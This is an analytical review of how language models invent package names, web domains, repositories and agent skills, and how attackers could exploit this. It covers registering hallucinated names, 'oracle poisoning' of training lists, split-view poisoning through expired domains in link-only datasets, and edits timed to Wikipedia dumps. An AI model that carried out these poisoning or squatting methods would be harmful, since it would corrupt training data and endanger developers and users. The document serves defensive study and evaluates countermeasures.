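The method depends on the list being correct. If an attacker registers an invented name before developers copy the list, software labels the name valid, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. Spracklen and colleagues call this "oracle poisoning" because an oracle is the part of a system that supplies the correct answers. They point out that nothing in the training loop would reveal the problem, and they recommend auditing the list first. They did not test such an attack or explain how to audit the list.

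The usual evaluation wouldn't reveal the problem either. This study used the same fixed list to label names during training and to score the model afterwards. An invented name that an attacker had registered would count as correct both times, so the reported error rate could fall while the model learned to recommend the attacker's package.

Churilov connects the registration data to this problem and concludes that the precondition occurs, but rarely. About 1% of the invented names in that study were registered within six months. On PyPI, the registry that adaptive unlearning used, the count was 22 of 1,746 names, or 1.3%. If developers took a fresh copy of the list at the end of that period, roughly one in 80 of the invented Python names would be counted as right instead of wrong.

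Invented names made up 21% of the smaller DeepSeek model's package mentions on the chosen prompts. If the same 1.3% of those mentions had switched labels, they would make up about 0.3% of all mentions, compared with the 2.6% that adaptive unlearning failed to remove. This rough estimate suggests that, at current rates, registered names would corrupt only a small part of the training signal.

Even so, the two kinds of error aren't equally harmful. Most of the leftover names would produce only an installation error, while a registered one would install something. That might be malware, but an empty package or an unrelated hobby project would also be the wrong answer, and training would reinforce it. Nobody has inspected most of the packages behind the 1.3%, and the only one with confirmed malware was on npm.

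An average is also a poor guide to a deliberate attack, since an attacker who wanted to protect one name would need to register only that name. No one has published a case of this being done to influence training, or a test of how strongly a model would respond.

Using an old package list would keep out recent registrations, but it would also treat some real packages as invented. When Churilov replaced package lists from 2025 with live checks, 84 of the Python names that had looked invented turned out to belong to packages that already existed when the models gave them. With the old lists, adaptive unlearning would have trained a model to avoid these packages. They outnumber the invented Python names that people registered over the following six months by nearly four to one, so an old list may do ordinary developers more harm than a poisoned one.

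### Blocking names as the model writes

Developers can also restrict which package names a model writes without retraining it. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built software that monitors a model's output and acts when the model starts to write a package name after the command `pip install`. At each step, the software sets the probability of a token to zero unless that token could continue the name into one of 706,618 names on PyPI. The name can end only when it fully matches one of those names.

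PackMonitor converts the list once into a stored map of permitted character sequences, so it doesn't have to search the whole list each time. Building the map takes about four seconds and loading it takes less than a tenth of a second. With PackMonitor running, the five small models in the test took 7% to 28% longer to answer.

In the test, a separate model wrote coding tasks designed to draw out invented names, with 1,000 rounds for each model tested. Without PackMonitor, between 3.3% and 8.4% of the recommended packages did not exist. PackMonitor reduced this to zero by design, since it can't produce a name that isn't on its list. In most cases the models still recommended roughly as many packages as before, so the drop did not come from them no longer making recommendations.

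The software had no effect on scores in HumanEval, a common coding test. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to retrain one DeepSeek model on clean examples, which cut its rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7% but also lowered its HumanEval score from 72.6% to 45.7%. HumanEval consists of short, self-contained problems that rarely call for installing a package, so the unchanged scores are only limited evidence that the software preserves coding ability.

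The test of PackMonitor did not measure whether the model chose the right package. When PackMonitor blocks a name, the model must write another from its list of real packages, which may still be useless for the task. The current version also covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers, so it wouldn't intervene when coding agents list packages in separate files, as they often do.

PackMonitor has the same registry problem as adaptive unlearning. Liu and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on a correct package list, and they suggest refreshing it regularly to include new packages. Each refresh would also add any invented names that people had registered since the last one.

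However, mistakes are much easier to undo in PackMonitor. If someone discovers that a package is malicious, the operator can delete its name from the list, and the next answer can't include it. A model that has learned the name through adaptive unlearning needs more training to forget it. PackMonitor also accepts a hand-picked list, so a company could limit its models to packages its staff have approved.

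Spracklen and colleagues argue for changing the model rather than filtering its output, since a filter has to run on every answer and doesn't protect people who use the model without it. That is a fair point about models that people download and run themselves. For a company that controls its own coding service, a filter list that staff can correct within minutes seems safer.

### Checking packages that exist

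Raj and Sahu built a detector to catch bad packages that are already in the registry. Its first layer looks up each name on PyPI and rejects any that is missing. The second layer scores the packages that exist, using eight features of the name, such as its length and its similarity to a popular package, and two from the package's record, its maintainer count and GitHub link. The two record features affect the score most, and a rule using only those two did as well as the full classifier, which combines 400 decision trees.

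Half of the detector's alarms, 90 of them, were for packages that existed. Those 90 alarms concerned only 36 different packages, and a single name, `pil`, accounted for 36 of the alarms. Raj and Sahu argue that a simple lookup therefore misses half of the threat, but the repeated names support a more modest conclusion.

`PIL` is the correct import name for Pillow, and at least five other names on the list, including `faiss` and `skimage`, are also the import names of well-known packages. These six names caused 54 of the 90 alarms. The detector checks import statements as well as install commands, so correct code may have set off many of the alarms.

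Raj and Sahu have a table that matches import names to the packages people should install. The detector consults it only when a name is missing from PyPI, because otherwise an attacker could register a familiar import name and the detector would accept the malicious package. As a result, the detector flags correct code whenever an unrelated package has the same name as the import. The warning is still useful to someone who is about to install `pil` instead of Pillow.

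Raj and Sahu acknowledge two further weaknesses in the detector. PyPI does not normally show outsiders how many maintainers a package has, so small, legitimate projects can look suspicious. Attackers could also make a package's record look more normal, and nobody has tested the detector against this.

Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) similarly argue in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* that a registry lookup is "structurally blind" to names that someone has already claimed. Their detector also considers a package's age, number of releases, author field and summary, and gives a probability instead of a yes or no. A name missing from the registry gets 0.98, while a package less than 180 days old with no named author gets 0.30, which is enough to send it to a person for review but not to block it.

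The 0.30 is an informed guess, and the detector is meant to revise it as reviewers report their findings. If they check *k* packages of this type and find no bad ones, the figure becomes 3/(10 + *k*). For example, 20 packages with no bad ones would lower it to 0.10.

Hillah and colleagues ran the detector on 1,734 pieces of code from six models. On ordinary programming tasks, the models invented almost no packages. On prompts about obscure or made-up libraries, the extra checks raised ten alarms that a lookup would have missed. These alarms involved just two packages, and no one has alleged anything wrong with either. At least one of the prompts included the package's name, so six of the ten alarms came from models using a name they had been given. Because the study used the registry to decide which names were real, it can't show whether any of the ten alarms was justified.

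Neither study shows how many malicious packages such checks would catch. The individual cases support using them, because there a package's record contains warnings that a simple lookup misses.

| Package | In the registry? | Age | Contents and upkeep | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli, February 2024 | Yes | About two months | Empty | A security researcher, not Hugging Face |
| react-codeshift, January 2026 | Yes | A few days | Empty | A security researcher, not the makers of either real tool |
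| `tabula`, which models confuse with `tabula-py` | Yes | At least 14 years | Last release in 2012 | An unrelated author |

Age would have raised suspicion about the first two packages but not about `tabula`. Its last release date is a warning sign, though many small, finished packages also go years without an update. The publisher is wrong in all three cases, but only someone who knows who the publisher should be would notice. The most reliable way to find out is to follow the install instructions on the project's own website or in its documentation, rather than rely on the name a model supplied.

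A package's popularity is poor evidence that it is legitimate. The fake huggingface-cli had tens of thousands of downloads, and Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, reports that one known malicious npm package was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Some of these downloads may come from people following the same bad advice, so a high count can reflect how common a mistake is.

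A package's age is more informative when compared with the date of the model's answer. Developers could use Churilov's comparison of these dates to audit the list for adaptive unlearning. They would record when models first gave each name that had no package. If a package later appeared under that name, they could leave the name out of training until someone had examined the package. Nobody has tested this, and it would miss any name that an attacker registered before the records began.

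## Web addresses and repositories that models invent

Models invent web addresses as well as package names. A user who asks for a bank's login page or a payment service's documentation may get an address that has never existed. Whether anyone can exploit the mistake depends on which part of the address the model made up.

### Paths, subdomains and domains

In the address `billing.example.com/help/refunds`, the domain is `example.com`. If nobody owns a domain, anyone can register it within minutes for a small fee. Only the domain's owner can set up a subdomain, such as `billing`. The path, `/help/refunds`, leads to a page on the owner's site.

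An invented path or subdomain on a real company's domain normally produces only an error. An invented domain is more dangerous because whoever registers it controls every subdomain and path under it. A phantom domain is an invented domain that an attacker could register or has already registered.

*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined code from four older GPT and Llama models. Between 13% and 23% of the scripts, stylesheets and other web resources that the code linked to were missing from domains that did exist, and an outsider can't supply those files. Only 1.67% to 3.35% of the domains were available to register or buy. One of these had belonged to a real software package before it expired, so the model had probably learned the name rather than invented it.

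People looking for a login page run into the same problem. For *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the security company Netcraft asked GPT-4.1 models in plain language where to log in to 50 brands. The models gave 97 domains. The right brand owned 64 of them, unrelated businesses owned five, and the other 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive. An attacker could have claimed only some of the 28, because parked domains already have owners, and Netcraft does not say how many. The models did worse on regional banks and credit unions than on global brands. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs as Scammers Exploit AI* (2025) had reported the results by 3 July 2025.

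### A count of 2.1 million addresses

The largest study is *Phantom Squatting*, published on 30 June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. The team used software to research the products, websites and developer services of 913 brands and generate 685,339 prompts about them. It designed the prompts to draw out mistakes, so the results don't measure how often ordinary questions produce a wrong address.

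The team sent the prompts to two small, low-cost models, unnamed in the study, that were released in April and June 2025. It used three settings of temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, and then checked every address in the answers.

| Result of the check | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct addresses | 2.1 million | 100% |
| Did not resolve (led nowhere) | 809,455 | 37.3% |
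| Flagged as high risk, such as parked domains | 41,313 | 1.9% |
| Flagged as malicious | 13,229 | 0.6% |

Reducing the randomness helped only partly: 34.6% of addresses led nowhere at the lowest temperature, compared with 43.1% at the highest. The choice of model mattered more. The June model had a lower failure rate than the April model (27.5% compared with 44.6%), but a fifth of its failures were wholly invented domains, and by these figures it gave more addresses that a stranger could take over.

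Across both models, 49.7% of the failures were invented paths, 39.5% were invented subdomains and 10.8% were invented domains. Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 domains that anyone could register, which is inconsistent with this breakdown. The invented domains account for about 87,630 addresses, and so at most that many different domains. All the other failures were, by the study's definitions, on domains that somebody already owned.

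The most likely explanation is that some of the "subdomain" failures were also on unregistered domains. In two of the study's cases, the models produced subdomains of a domain that nobody owned at the time. Until Unit 42 explains the difference, 250,000 is best treated as a rough count from an unclear method. Even 87,630 would be far more names than any company could buy to protect itself.

The 13,229 malicious addresses are a more immediate danger because they were already live. About two-thirds were flagged for malware and a sixth for phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into giving up passwords or payment details. Unit 42 calls these addresses hallucinated, but the study does not distinguish addresses a model invented from those it may have repeated from its training text.

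### Six registrations

Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watch list and compared the list with new registrations. It describes six cases in which someone else used, or at least registered, a domain that the models had produced.

| Brand in the name | Registration, relative to the models' output | What the team reports |
|---|---|---|
| A national postal service's online marketplace | 23 days after | Site stealing payment and identity details |
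| A national postal delivery service | 51 days after | Site offering a malicious Android app |
| A sports betting company | 45 days after | Site stealing login details |
| A rival betting company | 40 days after | Near-identical site by the same person or group |
| A European retail bank | 35 days after | A re-registration, with no attack described |
| A large bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months before | Site stealing staff login details |

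The postal marketplace is the most detailed case. On 8 March 2026, the two models produced 13 addresses on one unregistered domain that resembled the marketplace's name, some of them even at the lowest temperature. On 31 March, someone registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected card details, bank transfers and identity documents. Unit 42 noticed the registration the same day.

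The team also recovered the attacker's files, which included a project folder from an AI coding assistant. Session logs showed that the attacker had used the assistant to copy the real shop's pages, write the server software and build a control panel that worked through the messaging service Telegram.

### Did the attackers ask a model?

Unit 42 concludes that criminals are registering domains because models invent them. It writes that in the marketplace case "both parties arrived at the spoofed domain via the same mechanism", by which it means a language model's prediction.

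The evidence doesn't go that far. The logs show that the attacker used an AI assistant to build the site, but none of the tasks Unit 42 lists involves choosing a domain. A request for a domain name would likely appear in the logs, and Unit 42 reports none.

A simpler explanation is that models and fraudsters follow the same naming conventions, so they can arrive at the same address independently. Someone who wants to imitate a bank needs an address that its customers will believe, and the obvious choice is the bank's name plus an ordinary word. The partly redacted names in the study fit this pattern, with endings such as "login", "business" and "app". Models have learned these conventions from many real examples of company web addresses.

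The Emirati bank case supports this explanation. Someone registered that domain on 1 April 2025 and used it to steal passwords for nearly a year before the models produced the name. Unit 42 reasonably treats the match as confirmation that models give predictable names. But the registrant can't have got the name from the June model, and could have got it from the April one only if that model came out on the first day of the month. An older model might have suggested it, but the study gives no evidence of that. In this case, then, a criminal probably chose the name without help from either model that later produced it.

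The same date contradicts another of the study's claims. Unit 42 states that neither model could have learned the malicious domains' names from training data, because both came out before anyone registered the domains. That is true of the domains first registered in 2026, but not of the Emirati one.

The European bank's domain is weak evidence for a different reason. It was a re-registration, so a model could have seen the name in old text. Re-registrations are also very common. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminals invest millions in expired domains for illicit activities* (2026), buyers pick up about 65,000 expired domains a day, nearly one in five of all new registrations.

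That figure also helps indicate how many matches could happen by chance. It implies at least 325,000 new domains a day, or more than 16 million in the 51 days between the models' output and the registration in the postal delivery case. With a watch list of some 250,000 plausible names built around 913 well-known brands, a few matches with phishing sites would be unsurprising even if no criminals had used chatbots.

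Like Churilov's study of package names, this one reports no comparison group of equally plausible names that no model gave. The team could have made one by joining the same brand names to common words, removing any names the models had given, and watching both lists for the same period. Even if people had registered more names from the models' list, the models might just have been better at guessing which names people choose.

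Six cases are also very few compared with the 250,000 names on Unit 42's list. Only four, or about one in 62,500 names, were apparently new registrations that followed the models' output. This rate isn't really comparable with Churilov's finding that people registered about 1% of invented package names within six months. Unit 42 describes selected examples and does not say how many names on its list anyone registered, for any purpose.

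Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The study recommends several of the company's products and describes proactive discovery, which the company sells, as the only defence that addresses the root cause. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but outsiders can't easily repeat the work because the models are unnamed and the domains are redacted. The redaction was sensible, and the team offers the full domain names on request.

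OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is dated the day after the study. Its AI-generated summary makes the stronger claim, stating as fact that attackers register the domains models invent. The entry relies on the study, so it isn't independent evidence.

### Repositories and skills

Models also invent addresses for code repositories. An address on GitHub contains the name of the repository's owner, which users often leave out when they ask an assistant to fetch a project. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, a study from Tel Aviv University, Technion and the software company Intuit, tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without web search. The models named the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for ten popular repositories created in 2025, but 0.9% of the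 time for five older ones. In 27% of the answers about recent repositories, a stranger could have registered the owner name that the model gave. In one coding assistant, 93.4% of answers were right when it searched the web first, and 99.1% were wrong when it did not. The team also tested 14 agent skills chosen because their names were easy to get wrong. An assistant settled on a name nobody had registered in 127 of 140 attempts, a rate that doesn't apply to skills in general.

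The study also weakens the case that a matching name shows the attacker consulted a model. For half of the recent repositories, a person could guess the most common wrong answer without asking a model.

In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people ask for a recommendation instead of naming a skill. They put 15,000 prompts to 12 combinations of models and agent software, which together gave 5,669 different skill names that were in no registry and no public GitHub repository. On average, about 36% of the distinct names each system gave were invented, ranging from 6.5% to 62% across systems. The rate was higher for real questions from developer forums (43.1%) than for prompts based on an existing skill's description (29.4%). For many of the forum questions, no suitable skill existed.

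Most of these systems had web search and instructions to use it, yet they still invented names. Yuan and colleagues explain that searching for a familiar tool's name will find the tool even if nobody has published a skill with that name. In the repository tests, however, the search could find the project itself. Web search therefore helps when it finds the thing the user wants, rather than just a page that mentions the name.

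Making the systems look up skills before answering worked much better, cutting the share of invented skills from 40.8% to 3.2%. But the systems then often recommended nothing, and even the best-defended one named the right skill only about one time in six.

### No evidence of an effect on later training

These studies measure what current models and agents do, and therefore how exposed their users are. None of them trained a model, searched a training corpus for the invented names, or tested whether a later model had changed.

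Unit 42 tested two models released in 2025, so the sites in its clearest cases, which first appeared in 2026, can't have been in the models' original training data. Those sites could have entered the training data of later models, but the team did not check. Some of the 13,229 malicious addresses may have been in the two models' training data, so they are a better place to look for an effect on those models. But finding them there wouldn't show that anyone had put them there to influence a model.

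Spira and colleagues describe their attack as targeting software in use. They believe models get recent repositories wrong because the projects became known after training ended. If so, training on newer text should correct many of these mistakes, but models would make the same kind of mistake about projects launched after that training.

Only Netcraft claims that training is affected. It found a fake programming interface for the Solana cryptocurrency network that diverted payments to an attacker. It also found at least five people who had copied the code into their own public projects, and it writes that such repositories are "feeding back into the training loop". Public copies could end up in a training corpus, but Netcraft gives no evidence that these did or that any model learned from them.

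### Watching for predicted names

Defenders can use the same predictions. Unit 42's watch list works in four steps:

1. Software collects the addresses that models produce and keeps the domains that nobody has registered.
2. It compares those domains with a continuous feed of new registrations.
3. When one matches, it examines the page and checks whether the owner's details fit those of the real brand.
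4. It blocks a domain with signs of an attack and takes a harmless one, such as a company's own new site, off the list.

This can be useful even if no attacker consults a model, because the list only needs to contain names that attackers will choose. The postal cases show that it sometimes does. The team spotted the fake marketplace on the day it was registered and the fake app site within hours. Ordinary blocklists depend on earlier reports of abuse, so they often miss a site that is only a few hours old.

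How well the list works overall is unknown. Unit 42 does not report how many matches were harmless, or how many phishing sites aimed at the same 913 brands used names not on the list. It also doesn't compare the list with a simpler one made by adding common words to brand names. If the simpler list caught the same sites, the 685,339 prompts would have been unnecessary. The Emirati bank's case also shows that a list can't give advance warning of a domain already in use.

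Companies could instead buy the domains before anyone else does. Netcraft calls this impractical because models will always invent more. It sells monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the numbers support it. A company might reasonably buy the few names that models give most consistently and monitor the rest.

Reserving names is easier for a platform that controls all of them. Spira and colleagues suggest that platforms claim the most likely wrong names and redirect them to the real project. Yuan and colleagues also call for registries to reserve names. When Spira's team reported its findings, GitHub replied that letting people create repositories under available names is expected behaviour, not a security flaw. ClawHub, the marketplace where the team had tested skills, said it was considering reserving high-risk names and making assistants search for a skill and check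 its details before installing it.

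## Expired domains and timed edits in published datasets

An attacker who targets a published dataset has to predict what content will be collected and when, not what a model will say. Anyone can read a dataset's public list of web addresses to learn what its users will download, or a website's copying schedule to learn when the next copy is due.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much an outsider could do with this knowledge. The team came from Google, ETH Zurich, Nvidia and the security company Robust Intelligence, and the paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They examined whether an outsider could alter a training set at all, which hundreds of earlier papers on the effects of such attacks had assumed was possible.

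### Datasets that contain only links

Models that connect pictures with words train on images paired with captions. The published datasets often contain each caption and the web address of its image, but not the image itself. LAION-5B, from the non-profit research organisation LAION, lists more than five billion pairs, and the images would fill several hundred terabytes.

Datasets are published as links to save storage, but also because copying other people's pictures raises copyright and privacy problems. *Theia* (2026) gives copyright and bandwidth as the reasons Incidents1M, a collection of disaster and accident photographs, comes as a file of links. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) could keep its own copies because it was built from images understood to be in the public domain.

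To use a link-only dataset, a developer runs a program that downloads each listed image from the site that hosts it. The dataset's makers saw the images when they compiled the list, but a developer may download them years later. Split-view poisoning means changing what a listed address serves between those two times.

An expired domain makes it easy to replace a picture in a published dataset. A domain's holder pays a regular fee, and when the payments stop, anyone can register the name. The new owner can then put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who later downloads the dataset's pictures will get the replacement. The new owner doesn't need to know when those downloads will happen, but does have to keep paying for the domain. People who downloaded the pictures earlier still have the original. The new owner also can't change the caption or add entries, because the dataset's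 makers control the list of addresses and captions.

### How much was for sale

Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They checked which of these a registrar was offering for sale, leaving out names that resellers had already taken, and worked out how many images a buyer could control by spending $1,000 on domains. The table shows seven of the ten datasets, and the figures in its last two columns are minimums.

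| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
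| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

These shares are small, but earlier experiments had often needed to alter only about 0.01% of a dataset. In any of the ten, that much cost $60 a year or less at July 2023 prices. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 images. (The paper's text gives the range available for $1,000 as 0.02% to 0.79%, which doesn't match its own table. The table seems to use newer prices.)

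Older lists generally contain more expired domains. COYO-700M is an exception. When the team checked it on the day of its release, 30 August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. The list had taken nearly a year to compile, so some of the first sites collected had lapsed before its release.

### Who was still downloading

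Buying an expired domain lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people are still downloading it. To find out whether they were, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, the three with the most images and three chosen at random, and recorded the requests that arrived. In the abstract of a later talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini wrote that the purchases gave the team control over 0.01% of each dataset. They didn't use that control, and their server answered every image request with "not found", which download programs skip. The home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner.

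The team's six domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from search engines and other crawlers. The team counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains, including some from each domain, and if listed images made up at least half of its requests there. Many visitors also requested the images in the same order as the list. That order is random, so they were very likely working through the list.

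By this measure, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The paper gives the period as twelve months in one place and six in another, so the monthly figures in the table are a better guide. They are probably too low for the biggest datasets, because many people download smaller subsets instead, and downloads split across several IP addresses aren't counted.

Developers still assemble datasets this way. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that DataComp's CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B, also consists of links. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports that fewer than 90% of the DataComp images it needed could be downloaded. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a much larger download that ran until April 2026 and retrieved 76.1% of the files, or about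 283 million.

The danger is a link that still works but now leads to something else, since missing images don't poison anything. A simple check for dead links won't find these changed links. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) gives an idea of how many such a check misses among web pages that AI systems had cited. By server status code, 11.8% of the links were dead. The share that no longer led to the cited content was 16.0% once the count included pages that loaded normally but turned out to be error messages, substitutes or parked domains. The study did not look at who owned the pages.

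### A test on a model, and a search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether $1,000 worth of domains could change a version of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. They worked on a private copy of LAION-400M, so the altered images never reached anyone else.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes two tests. In the first, the researchers picked ten categories, such as "apple", and an unrelated picture for each. For each category, they found 1,000 captions that mentioned it and whose images were hosted on cheap expired domains, then replaced those images with the unrelated picture. After training, the model put the picture in the wrong category in 60% of cases. In the second test, they tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion reject ten harmless pictures as unsafe, and succeeded for 90%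 of them.

Each target required altering only 0.00025% of the dataset. A single training run included the altered images for all 20 targets, so they made up about 0.005% of the total. This is evidence of a training effect, and it shows that an attacker doesn't need to control the captions. But it comes from one run of one fairly small image model, and it doesn't show what the same share of altered text would do to a language model.

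To see whether anyone had already done this, the team searched for domains that had changed owner since the dataset came out and now served different images. They found one among the CC-3M domains with more than ten images. A reseller had bought it and was answering every image request with an advert.

LAION-400M was harder to search because, by August 2022, about 183 million of its images no longer closely matched the originals. The team inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images. Many were for sale or still belonged to their original owners, and none looked malicious.

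This search could easily have missed an attacker who changed a few hundred images on one small site, especially if the new pictures resembled the old ones. The result makes a large, crude attack on these two datasets before late 2022 unlikely, but it is little evidence against a small one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, still described the poisoning of web-scale datasets as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical".

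### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment would rarely reach a training corpus. But dataset makers usually work from dumps, the complete snapshots that the Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia's operator, publishes at regular intervals, rather than from the live site. If someone makes a false edit just before the software copies an article, the dump will keep the false version even if a volunteer corrects the article soon afterwards.

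Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for editing a page shortly before it is saved in a dataset dump, which leaves moderators too little time to revert the change. The error can last a long time because people keep using old dumps, as the Olmo 3 team did.

In 2022, dumps of the English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, and Wikimedia published each dump's progress. Researchers could therefore predict, to within about 30 minutes, when most articles would be copied.

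The researchers made no edits themselves. To estimate how long a bad edit survives, they measured the time between edits and the corrections that undid them in 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history. About 32% of the corrections took more than an hour. They combined these times with their predictions and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles.

In effect, 6.5% is the average chance that a single well-timed edit would end up in the dump. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that bans and limits on rapid editing would probably prevent anyone from altering 6.5% of the encyclopedia in one night.

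The figure may also be too low for a single edit, because when the team couldn't tell exactly when the software had copied an article, they assumed the time that was worse for the attacker. But they used hindsight to choose the best moment to edit. They also counted corrections of every kind, not just those of deliberate falsehoods. Editors might remove deliberate falsehoods faster than ordinary mistakes if they are obvious, or more slowly if they are subtle.

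Of the 35 other language editions the team examined, 22 looked more exposed than the English one. Estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so it is easier to predict when a given article will be copied. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia for these languages, because less other text is available.

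This part of the study covers the attack only up to the dump. The team did not train a language model on altered articles or look for past edits that someone had timed in this way.

### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues reported their results to the maintainers of all ten image datasets and to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

For the image lists, they recommended publishing a checksum with each link. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file does, so a download program can discard any image that no longer matches. Checksums were added to six datasets: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. They also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

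Checking images against their original checksums is optional because it removes so many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those were identical to the originals. A strict check would have discarded the other 62%, nearly all of them presumably harmless, since websites often resize and re-save their pictures. Carlini and colleagues report that LAION-400M made its checksums optional "because many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

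The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The team replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, including three released after the first version of the paper. The reviewers had a point about novelty, since checksums are an old and well-understood defence, but anyone downloading the datasets without them was still vulnerable.

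LAION's checksums also helped it remove links to suspected child sexual abuse images. It withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after the Stanford Internet Observatory found such links in the dataset. Child-protection groups supplied checksums for known illegal images, and LAION compared them with those it had calculated in early 2023 because of Carlini and colleagues' study. This let LAION remove 2,236 links without anyone having to open them (LAION, 2024).

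The reissued dataset, Re-LAION-5B, still lists about 5.5 billion pairs. All of its links come from the original, which LAION built from Common Crawl data up to September 2022, so the list will contain more expired domains every year. LAION's *Open by default* directs visitors from its historical datasets to the updated one, and in October 2025 LAION still maintained a public page for the new lists.

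LAION argues that comparing checksums keeps unknown images out of a training set assembled from these links, but this works only for users who run the comparison. LAION does not state whether it calculated the checksums from its original downloads or from new ones made in early 2023. If it used new ones, any image that had changed before then would also pass the comparison.

### A new schedule for Wikipedia's dumps

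Carlini and colleagues suggested two ways to protect the dumps. If Wikimedia copied articles in random order over 24 hours, attackers could no longer time their edits precisely, and by the researchers' estimate 89.5% of articles would be safe from a random malicious edit. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each dump for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before publishing it. That would catch about 90% of the edits that people eventually undo, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

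Wikimedia has since changed its dumps, though apparently not because of poisoning. In January 2026, staff dropped the mid-month dump and began publishing a new type of export alongside the old one. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), which records the decision, recommends the new files because they are more stable and doesn't mention poisoning. An earlier planning page, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), gives guaranteed service levels as the aim. Wikimedia's download page now offers monthly snapshots and advises against using the old page files.

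With one dump a month, an attacker has half as many dates to aim for. The new exports also come from a central store of page content instead of the old article-by-article process, so the 6.5% estimate doesn't apply to them, and the figure could be higher or lower. The old system still produces the file that contains only articles and a few related pages, and staff have no plans to remove it.

The new exports come with checksums (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, 2025). These confirm that a downloaded file is the one Wikimedia published, but they would not detect a false edit in that file.

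Developers can also avoid the dumps. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers a ready-made dataset of English and French articles for machine learning, which it updated in May 2026. An estimate based on the 2022 dumps doesn't apply to that dataset either.

### Text from domains that have changed hands

Expired domains affect text corpora differently. Common Crawl saves the text of each page, so someone who buys a domain today can't alter last year's snapshot. But if the crawler visits the domain again, the next snapshot will contain whatever the new owner has published. Carlini and colleagues consider this harder to defend against, because web pages change constantly for legitimate reasons and there is no trusted original to compare them with.

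To measure how much of a text corpus comes from domains under new ownership, researchers would have to match each page's crawl date with the domain's registration history. Carlini and colleagues did something similar for images when they searched for attacks. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) follows individual domains through successive Common Crawl snapshots, but it measures how well the crawler covers the web, not who owns the sites.

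Crawled pages can also be left out of training datasets. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched the matching parts of FineWeb, a public training corpus, for 36 pages of machine-made nonsense that Common Crawl had captured, and found one.

Journalists have documented many old news sites that now have new owners. *The case of the zombie newspaper in Southern Oregon* (Chávez and Haas, 2025) reports that AI-generated content has taken over the website of the Ashland Daily Tidings, an Oregon newspaper that closed in 2023. The Southwest Journal in Minneapolis shut at the end of 2020. According to Twin Cities Business' *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave*, a Delaware company that specialises in search rankings now runs its domain and has put invented bylines on some of the paper's old articles.

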